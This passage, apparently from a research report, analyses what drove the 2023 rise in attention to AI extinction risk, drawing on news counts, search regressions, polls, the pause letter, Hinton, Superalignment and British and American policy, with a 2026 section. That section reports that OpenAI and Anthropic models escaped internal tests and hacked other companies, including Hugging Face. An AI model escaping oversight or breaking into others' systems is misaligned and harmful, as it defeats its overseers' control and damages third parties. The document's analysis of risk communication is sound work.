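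OpenAI published its first plan to automate alignment research in August 2022, during the "before" period, so any coverage it attracted that autumn is part of the baseline and would make the later rise look slightly smaller. There can't have been much coverage, because only 15 articles on the 18 sites mentioned AGI in those six months.

Monthly counts better separate ChatGPT's effect on news coverage from that of the warnings, which came after coverage had already risen. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, collected headlines about AI from 100 leading outlets up to 29 March 2023. The monthly total more than tripled from 748 in December to 2,716 in February, before either GPT-4 or the pause letter. *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, also found that online coverage rose sharply in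 January and February, and linked the timing to new products, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's announcement of Bard.

The rise in AI coverage began with products and companies, and most of that first wave was not about danger. Karanouh found more positive headlines than negative ones, and "stock", "launch" and "market" were among the dozen most common words. On American television, business channels covered ChatGPT more than general cable news did, according to CJR. A count of all AI stories is therefore a poor guide to how worried people were.

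Extinction became a major topic later in the spring. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked increase from about 2017. Nerlich associated the sharp rise in interest in 2023 with Hinton, the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement, but did not estimate the effect of each.

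Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, both at least as famous as Hinton, were warning about AI in British newspapers by the mid-2010s. Yet Nerlich's search found only about 200 articles in the British press from 2007 to June 2023, including those from the surge itself. The true number must be higher, because searching for "existential risk" would miss many articles that used other words. Even so, this suggests that famous people's warnings received far less coverage before the public had a capable chatbot to try. If so, some of the articles from spring 2023 would not have appeared without both the models and the warnings.

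Swedish opinion pages suggest that ChatGPT drew more attention to present-day harms than to extinction. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three native speakers each classified a share of them. The core argument concerned a short-term risk, such as unreliable facial recognition, in 31 pieces and a long-term or existential risk in 11. The other 32 made no core argument about risk. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, and those about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones.

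One of the long-term pieces, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter. So some people were already worried about extinction before the letter, though one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces and politicians wrote none. Bruinsma and colleagues' search continued for more than three months after Superalignment's launch, but 11 articles are too few to detect any effect of the launch.

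### Searches for alignment

In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for AI Impacts, Stewart (2023) looked for a jump in searches about AI alignment after ChatGPT's release, but could not tell whether ChatGPT had affected them. By 23 February 2023, American searches for OpenAI had grown about fifteenfold since ChatGPT's announcement. Worldwide searches about alignment had roughly quadrupled over two years, but were still only about as common as searches about colonising the moon.

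The growth in alignment searches therefore started well before ChatGPT, and before OpenAI's plan of August 2022. Stewart could have missed a modest effect, having judged the graph by eye, and counts for such an obscure subject tend to be noisy. But alignment searches did not jump nearly as much as searches for OpenAI. In its first 12 weeks, ChatGPT seems to have interested people much more in using AI than in the research needed to make it safe.

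Nerlich had heard of "alignment" only in connection with car tyres before starting to write an article on existential risk, and then saw the term everywhere. The article appeared on 15 June 2023, almost three weeks before Superalignment was announced. One writer's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that the idea had already spread beyond specialists that spring.

### A regression on search data

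In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance analysed searches more formally to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from current harms such as algorithmic bias. ChatGPT was a confounder because it probably increased searches for both.

The researcher dealt with this by drawing a causal diagram. General interest in AI affects interest in existential risk, and both affect interest in the outcome, which might be a current harm or a campaigner against such harms. A linear version of the model is:

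Y = a + bX + cA + e

Y is search interest in the outcome, X is search interest in existential risk, A is general search interest in AI, and e covers everything else that affects Y. Including A in effect compares times when general interest in AI was the same but interest in existential risk differed. The coefficient b is the estimated effect of interest in existential risk on Y.

Using searches from January 2022 onwards, the researcher could not distinguish most of the effects from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Neither is large, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a typical week only from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. Copyright is also a poor test,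 because many people search for the term for reasons unrelated to AI.

These estimates are causal only if the diagram is correct, and in particular if the hidden influences on the three kinds of interest are independent of each other. They probably aren't. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and bias would increase searches for both, which would wrongly appear in the regression as an effect of one on the other. The researcher called the evidence weak because the model probably left out confounders like this.

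The diagram also has no arrow from interest in existential risk back to general interest in AI. Yet the pause letter surely led some people who had paid little attention to AI to look it up. Holding general interest fixed would remove that part of the letter's effect.

The model's main limitation for dividing credit is that it treats interest in existential risk as the cause, while the question here is what caused that interest. It has no term for Superalignment, the pause letter or any other event. It assumes that general interest in AI feeds concern about existential risk, so it can't be evidence that ChatGPT caused the concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does argue that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then increased the concern, on the grounds that this explanation is simpler than the reverse.

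Experiments are better suited to testing whether accounts of existential risk distract people from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people whom Hoes and Gilardi exposed to such accounts became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This gives some reason to think that the coverage of spring 2023 alarmed its readers, whatever had caused the coverage. The finding doesn't show how many people read it or how long their alarm lasted.

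### After Superalignment

In the same search data, interest in existential risk and in prominent safety advocates fell back towards its earlier level after the spring, while interest in several current harms continued to grow. If the Superalignment announcement in July had greatly increased public concern about extinction, that decline should have slowed or reversed. The announcement might still have slowed it slightly, or caused a peak that lasted only a few days.

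*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful news series for finding such a peak. It counts 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published between January 2018 and November 2023, by week and topic. The paper notes peaks in stories about companies' technology in the two weeks from 12 February 2023, which it links to Bard and Bing, and a peak in stories about regulation and security in the week of 7 May, which it links to a White House meeting of technology executives on 4 May. Hinton's departure from Google was also in the news that month, so the meeting may not fully explain the May peak.

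Xian and colleagues mention no peak in July, but they give the February and May peaks as examples, so they may have left out a smaller one. Their topics are also broad. "Regulation and security" includes phishing and European law, so a few dozen articles about Superalignment could easily go unnoticed in its weekly total.

Television data shows nothing unusual either, though it measures a different kind of interest. *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest*, from the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, found that mentions of generative AI and large language models on business channels surged in April 2023 and settled at a fairly stable level in July. General news channels hardly used the terms. Channels could have covered an announcement about superintelligence without using either term, so this is only weak evidence that television ignored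 it.

Interest in ChatGPT may have been falling when OpenAI announced Superalignment. Loukides (2023) reported in *The ChatGPT Surge* that it was the sixth most common search on O'Reilly's online learning platform in May, the eighth in June and the nineteenth in July. The platform's users are largely technical, and some may have searched less because they had learned how to use ChatGPT. But if interest also fell among the wider public, comparing June with July would understate Superalignment's effect.

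Elon Musk's company xAI launched soon after Superalignment, and the Center for AI Safety covered both in the same issue of its newsletter, so a rise in weekly coverage at that time could be due to either. *What is 'AI alignment'?* (Snoswell, 2023), a critical introduction to alignment, appeared on 12 July, one week after the Superalignment announcement. The timing suggests that Superalignment may have prompted the article, but it opens with European regulation, the planned British summit and an Australian consultation as signs of the new interest in AI safety.

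A rough calculation suggests that the effect would be hard to see. If Superalignment had led each of the 18 sites in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample to publish one extra article in a month, that would have added about 2 percent to the 842 articles a month that the sites together averaged after ChatGPT, or about 5 percent to the roughly 377 with danger language. Monthly totals vary by more than that for other reasons. To match the growth that had already taken place by the end of May, the announcement would have had to produce about 40 extra articles per site per month.

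## The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction-risk statement

Four public warnings came out between late March and the end of May 2023: the pause letter, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, Geoffrey Hinton's interview on leaving Google, and the extinction-risk statement. Because all four came before Superalignment, the main alternative explanation for the surge they might account for is the new AI models. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 provoked the warnings, much of the warnings' effect was indirectly due to the models. And if most people were already worried, the warnings may have affected news coverage more than public opinion.

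### What each warning asked for

The pause letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Only a few companies were training models that large, and the Future of Life Institute wanted the time spent making AI safer and easier to understand. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so to sign, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the eventual number of signatories at over 30,000. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed competition for the pace of development, which would explain why the letter asked every laboratory to stop at the same time.

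Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Hinton made no formal demand, but resigned so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He now expected AI to become smarter than people much sooner than he once had.

The extinction-risk statement listed human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and called for reducing the risk to be "a global priority". Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety said it hoped to build a broad coalition, and that extinction was one of several urgent risks, along with misinformation, bias and cyberattacks. The statement proposed no policy, which probably made it easier to sign.

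The company heads' signatures on the extinction-risk statement weaken the argument that Superalignment drew attention because a company was admitting its own technology could be deadly. OpenAI's chief executive had already made that admission by signing the statement five weeks earlier, so only the deadline and the promised computing power were new in July.

### Whether the new models prompted the warnings

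The best evidence on why people signed the pause letter comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a class project by two MIT students. They emailed 143 early signatories, many of them at MIT, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of those. Both students acknowledged that the sample was small and unrepresentative.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line, and another signatory had not read the whole letter. The signatories signed to give companies an excuse to be cautious, push regulators to act or get the public to pay attention. Many worried more about convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs and companies that release products they don't understand.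 A newspaper reader who saw a thousand experts' names under a letter about losing control of civilisation would have got a different impression of their concerns.

All 37 objected to the speed of AI development, and many of their complaints were about recent events. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, complained that companies doubled down even when their systems did ridiculous things in demonstrations. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4, there would have been much less of a race to complain about. But the underlying worries were often older. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, pointed to a passage in his own textbook about systems that do exactly what someone asked for instead of what that person wanted. The new models seem to have given people with old worries a reason to sign something that month. It is impossible to say how many would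 have signed a similar letter a year earlier.

Hinton's case is clearer. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and by May 2023 he no longer did. The New York Times interview dated his change of mind to the previous year, when Google and OpenAI were building language systems using much larger amounts of data. Progress in AI prompted his warning, but he might have changed his mind even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, because as a Google employee he knew about systems that the public had never used. The release probably did more to increase his audience than to change his mind.

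Hinton did not mention plans to automate alignment in his explanation, and Struckman and Kupiec do not include them in their list of motives. The closest link is Jan Leike, who had co-written OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment, but his warning in March 2023 was about hasty products. The Center for AI Safety recalled that he cautioned against "scrambling to integrate LLMs everywhere" only days before OpenAI let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases.

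### Opinion before and after

Before any of the four warnings, many Americans were already worried about AI. In a telephone poll of 805 adults in late January 2023, 55 percent were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 percent in 2015 (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). ChatGPT, then two months old, may explain part of the rise. But the polls were eight years apart, so the rise could have begun before its release, and people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

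YouGov, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) and the Pew Research Center (2026) also repeated some of their survey questions. The table shows which of the main events fell between the two survey dates.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% (April 2015) | 55% (January 2023) | ChatGPT |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (summer 2023) | GPT-4, all four warnings, Superalignment |
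| Britons who name AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) | ChatGPT, GPT-4, all four warnings |
| Americans who worry about AI "only a little bit" or not at all | 71% (April 2023) | 68% (June 2023) | Hinton, extinction-risk statement |
| Americans concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) | Hinton, extinction-risk statement, Superalignment, Bletchley |

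The large rises all span long periods that included many events. Pew's figure rose 14 points in under eight months and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, so whatever changed in the first half of 2023 or shortly afterwards has lasted. The British figure comes from YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). AI was the only cause of extinction that more people chose than the year before. However, respondents could pick up to three causes and were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetime, so many may only have ranked AI higher among causes they considered unlikely.

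Opinion hardly changed between surveys taken after the pause letter. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random American in early June 2023 had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a random American in mid-April, where 50 percent would mean no difference. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) repeated the extinction question on 20 November and found a three-point fall, which could come from differences between the surveys. If Hinton's resignation, the extinction-risk statement, Superalignment or the Bletchley summit had alarmed many Americans, the effect had faded by then. A year later the figure was down to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs.

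We have no comparison that isolates the pause letter's effect on public concern. Monmouth's 55 percent in January and YouGov's 46 percent in April don't show that the letter calmed people down, because Monmouth asked by telephone whether AI "could eventually" pose a threat, while YouGov asked online whether it "will" end the human race. The age patterns also differed, with older people more worried in Monmouth's sample, but adults under 30 twice as likely to be concerned as those over 64 in YouGov's second April survey.

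That survey also included a small experiment, in which YouGov randomly gave its 1,000 respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question didn't mention the letter, 61 percent when it described the letter and its thousand signatories, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' arguments. With about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance. Many respondents had presumably heard of the letter already, which would shrink any effect. This is still the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that the signatories' names added little support for a proposal that most people already liked.

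### Agreement and persuasion

A few days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction-risk statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. This does not show that the statement changed anybody's mind. *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds* (De Gent, 2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans called AI a threat to humanity's future in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-May, before the statement came out. Most people who agreed with the statement in June would probably have agreed in May.

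Agreeing with the statement also did not mean worrying much day to day, as the 68 percent in the table shows. People who rejected the statement commonly objected that other problems were more pressing. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, about 23 percent of those who rejected it did not accept that AI would cause extinction.

Survey answers about extinction risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66 percent of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead, and the median answer was 15 percent. Because the question changed, these results don't show a large shift in opinion over the two months. A July poll of American voters found 70 percent agreement with the statement, up from 59 percent of adults in June. Superalignment was announced between those two polls, but the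 increase isn't evidence that the programme made people more worried, because different pollsters ran the polls and sampled different groups.

Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the letter's organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term. It argued that the debate had deepened public unease and that the letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. As evidence it cited voters' answers to pollsters and new activity by governments, but both could have had other causes. The polls show little sign of growing unease after April, though the letter could have had most of its effect by then.

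The claim about voicing fears is more plausible. A letter can make it respectable to say in public what people already thought in private, and a poll of private opinion would not detect that change. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. But Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, and researchers who study AI's present harms objected that it drew attention away from those harms.

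Surveying the same people before and after a warning comes closer to measuring persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent.

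That makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, so the median could only move in big steps. The mean rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed with the extinction-risk statement on arrival. There was no comparison group, and people answered the second survey straight after hearing the author, which may have put some pressure on them.

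Of the 15 people in the Harvard survey who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Most of the public in spring 2023 were also newcomers, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion. But they mostly saw headlines rather than hearing an hour of argument, and the survey can't show whether the change lasted even a week.

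Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Of these experts, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, but this lack of familiarity does not seem to have made them easy to persuade.

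### September 2026

More than three years later, another warning drew far more attention than most earlier ones. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the risk at over 10 percent within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

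By 17 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all backed slower AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

This warning appears to have raised attention without any new consumer product, but similar warnings had achieved much less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, notes that Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. Leike was much better known than Coxon and also accused his employer of neglecting safety. Coxon's language was blunter, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, so much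 of it must come from circumstances or luck.

Circumstances had changed a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from internal tests in July and hacked into other companies. One victim was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and Coxon cited that attack as a warning shot in posts that the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduced. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed a letter in July about pacing AI development. In May, the Center's *AISN #73* had credited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 with making AI safety more visible in Washington, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the time Coxon resigned.

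Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose during 2026. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it. A small early push, perhaps from an algorithm or a few large accounts, can then make one post spread worldwide while a nearly identical one goes largely unnoticed.

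Coxon's post very probably explains why the burst of attention came that week, but it explains much less of the burst's size. The episode is decent evidence that a warning can set off a wave of attention without a new product to prompt it, but poor evidence that one could do so among people who had never used a capable AI system or heard of one misbehaving. Hinton's warning in 2023 had help from ChatGPT, which had already multiplied news coverage of AI. Lichtenberg understates this help in arguing that the warning had to succeed on its own merits because there was no public backlash to build on.

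Opinion again seems to have moved less than attention. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, against 36 percent in August, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 1,277. A Politico poll of 13–15 September found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) had reported in early June that 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely. The two figures can't show a rise, because someone who sees a "moderate" risk need not think extinction likely.

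Automation featured in the alarm of 2026, but not in that of spring 2023. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and Hubinger said he feared the same thing. Their concern was the automation of AI development in general, which is much broader than automated alignment. Coxon mentioned alignment only to say that trying to "speedrun" it would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better course.

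## Government action in Britain and the United States

The British government promised £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce 72 days before OpenAI announced Superalignment. By 18 June 2023, more than two weeks before the OpenAI announcement, ministers had assigned the taskforce to AI safety research and called an international summit on the subject. The American case is less clear, because the companies' voluntary commitments, the executive order and the American safety institute all came after Superalignment.

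The table lists the main British decisions, with the reasons ministers gave at the time.

| Date in 2023 | Decision or event | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Taskforce announced | ChatGPT, Google's Bard, national capability |
| 24 April | £100 million for the taskforce | Economic growth, public services, national capability, public trust |
| 24 May | Prime minister meets three company heads | Risks up to "existential threats", public confidence |
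| 7 June | Summit announced | Expert warnings, agreement among the G7, Britain's standing in AI |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth appointed to chair the taskforce | Safety research before the summit, growth |
| 7 September | Taskforce renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce | Risks to public safety and global security |
| 26 October | AI Safety Institute announced | Surprise at AI's progress, the need for tests independent of companies |

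### The £100 million

Ministers first announced the taskforce in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update of Britain's foreign and defence strategy. *UK Integrated Review Refresh*, from the defence think tank RUSI, dates the update to 13 March, the day before GPT-4's release and nine days before the pause letter. Those two events may have affected the size or timing of the taskforce's funding in April, but they came too late to explain why Britain wanted a taskforce.

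The strategy explained the decision in one paragraph. ChatGPT and Bard had shown the potential of foundation models, which are large AI models that people can use for many tasks, and the taskforce would advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in them. The paragraph doesn't mention safety, and it comes from a chapter on gaining an advantage over other countries.

Government advisers had been asking for something similar since shortly after ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022, the AI Council, a panel of outside experts, wrote to the science minister asking for a plan to "secure advantage" in large language models, according to *AI Council*, a summary of the panel's work. The council again called for national capability in an April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation Models Opportunity*, partly so that Britain could test models before anyone deployed them.

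Rivalry with other countries was explicitly part of the argument. In February 2023, Adrian Joseph, a senior BT executive who sat on the council, told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and might lose out to large technology companies and possibly China. Tech Monitor, which reported his evidence, also quoted Mike Wooldridge of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. He said the institute had been pressing for a sovereign AI capability for a year. Its campaign therefore began before ChatGPT's release, but ministers set up the taskforce only afterwards.

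When the UK government funded its AI taskforce in April, ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services, with the first trials due within six months. The government compared the taskforce to the one that had obtained Britain's Covid vaccines. Its announcement presented safety mostly as a way to get businesses and the public to trust and adopt AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went further and called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned extinction or the pause letter, published a month earlier.

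So at least part of the £100 million was not originally meant for safety. By November, ministers were describing the same sum as more than any other country was spending on AI safety. Anyone who counts it as part of the surge has to explain both why the government decided to spend £100 million on AI and why it made safety a main purpose. ChatGPT and the fear of falling behind explain the first decision fairly well. The second developed gradually in May and June.

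### Sunak's turn to safety

At the end of March, the UK government's white paper on AI regulation mentioned existential risk only in passing, as a high-impact but low-probability risk. On 24 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed it with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023) lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The company heads also agreed to work with the taskforce, which now had to develop approaches to AI safety as well as improve public services.

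TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. Two people who knew about the meeting said he asked why the three had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

The declaration sounds like the extinction-risk statement, but the Center for AI Safety published that statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing, in which case it influenced him before the public had heard of it. Or the two sources, speaking more than a year later, may have confused two conversations, in which case something else had worried him by 24 May. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed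 an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026), but we can't tell whether this was before the meeting because we don't know the month.

TIME also reports that at the meeting Sunak invited the three to the summit, which Britain was already planning for November. If this is right, the plan for a summit came before the extinction-risk statement was published. But TIME appears to be mistaken about the declaration, so it may be mistaken about this too.

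After the statement was published, Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as the Center for AI Safety reported. About a week later, the UK government announced the summit, citing the experts' warning, the G7 leaders' discussion of AI at Hiroshima in May, Britain's position as third in the world in AI, and its freedom to act quickly outside the European Union. In a speech later in June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks.

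ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers in June as panicked, with the extinction-risk statement fresh in their minds and chatbots spreading quickly. The article was written months later, just before the Bletchley summit, so hindsight may have simplified its account. But the official reasons and the press accounts agree that expert warnings mattered more in June than in March or April.

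Ian Hogarth's appointment as chair showed that the taskforce's purpose had changed. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written a widely read article in the *Financial Times* in April about the race to "God-like AI". In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, he said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". Ministers still talked about growth and public services, but safety research was to be a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth probably pushed the taskforce further towards safety, but ministers would have been unlikely to choose him if they had wanted only a national chatbot.

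OpenAI announced Superalignment 17 days later. The programme could have encouraged ministers to continue, but they had already chosen their direction.

### Bletchley and the British institute

The plans became more specific over the summer. The *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, set out five objectives for the summit, starting with a shared understanding of the risks from the most powerful AI systems. It also named the taskforce's seven outside advisers. They included Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, who ran an alignment research centre; and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

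In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak said that humanity could lose control of AI "completely" to a superintelligence, and that this could lead to extinction. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute the same day, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was also pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

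Twenty-eight countries, including China, took part in the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November. They agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which put a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems. A smaller group also backed cooperation between governments and companies on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies in this group, but not China.

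The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the case for the institute. In the foreword, Donelan called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from further advances. It would test advanced models, do safety research and share information with other governments, companies and the public.

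Officials gave two main reasons for testing AI models inside government. Companies did most of the existing tests on their own models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests for national-security risks also required secret knowledge that only governments had. The institute would have no power to stop a release, and its tests would not certify any model as safe.

The founding paper also divided the original taskforce's work. The institute kept safety research and testing, while Donelan's department kept the work on public services and national capability, which had been the taskforce's main purposes in March.

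### American decisions

The White House seems to have begun speaking more seriously about extinction risk from AI during the spring. On 30 March, a reporter asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, and she laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety contrasted her laughter with a new federal plan for AI research, which called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence".

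That contrast probably exaggerates the change. The White House published the plan on 23 May, a week before the extinction-risk statement, and officials usually spend months writing such documents. Those who wrote this one may have taken the risk seriously all along, whatever the press secretary thought in March.

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe. The administration also announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes and a public event where hackers would test leading models. News that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI had broken only three days earlier. Such a meeting takes longer than that to arrange, so his warning probably affected the coverage of the meeting more than the decision to hold it.

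On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have outside experts test their models before release, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. OpenAI had announced Superalignment only 16 days earlier. Seven competing companies are unlikely to have negotiated a joint agreement that quickly, and none of these promises depended on using AI to do alignment research. The programme might have made OpenAI look like a more trustworthy partner, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

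The White House also said in July that it was developing an executive order, which President Biden signed on 30 October. *Redefining AI governance*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, summarises the order's safety rules: testing standards, a requirement that companies notify the government while training certain models, and disclosure of safety test results. The reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

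The order also covered fraud, privacy, discrimination and jobs. Much of that agenda was older than ChatGPT, since the White House had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. So neither the extinction warnings nor any alignment programme explains the whole order.

Many things could have influenced Biden, including a film. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that they had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that it gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". Reed was at least half joking, and work on the order may well have started before the film came out in July. It is also easier for officials to name a film as an influence than to say how much difference it made.

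In London on 1 November, just before attending the summit, Harris announced the American AI Safety Institute. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards. According to TIME, the British institute had about ten times the American institute's budget.

### Mentions of automated alignment

None of six British government documents from 2023 names Superalignment or proposes using AI systems to do alignment research. The six are the April funding announcement, the joint statement of 24 May, the summit announcement, the announcement of Hogarth's appointment, the September statement to Parliament and the institute's founding paper. This finding doesn't cover the American documents or the papers governments agreed at Bletchley.

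Only the last two of the six came out after 5 July. The earlier four could have mentioned OpenAI's 2022 plan, but all were short and had little technical detail.

The founding paper is the best place to look for automated alignment, since it is long and lists possible research projects. These include studying models trained on AI-generated data and finding ways to release models openly without causing harm. Automated alignment would have fitted on this list, but the paper mentions automation only in its section on loss of control, where officials treated AI research by AI as a danger and suggested tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones.

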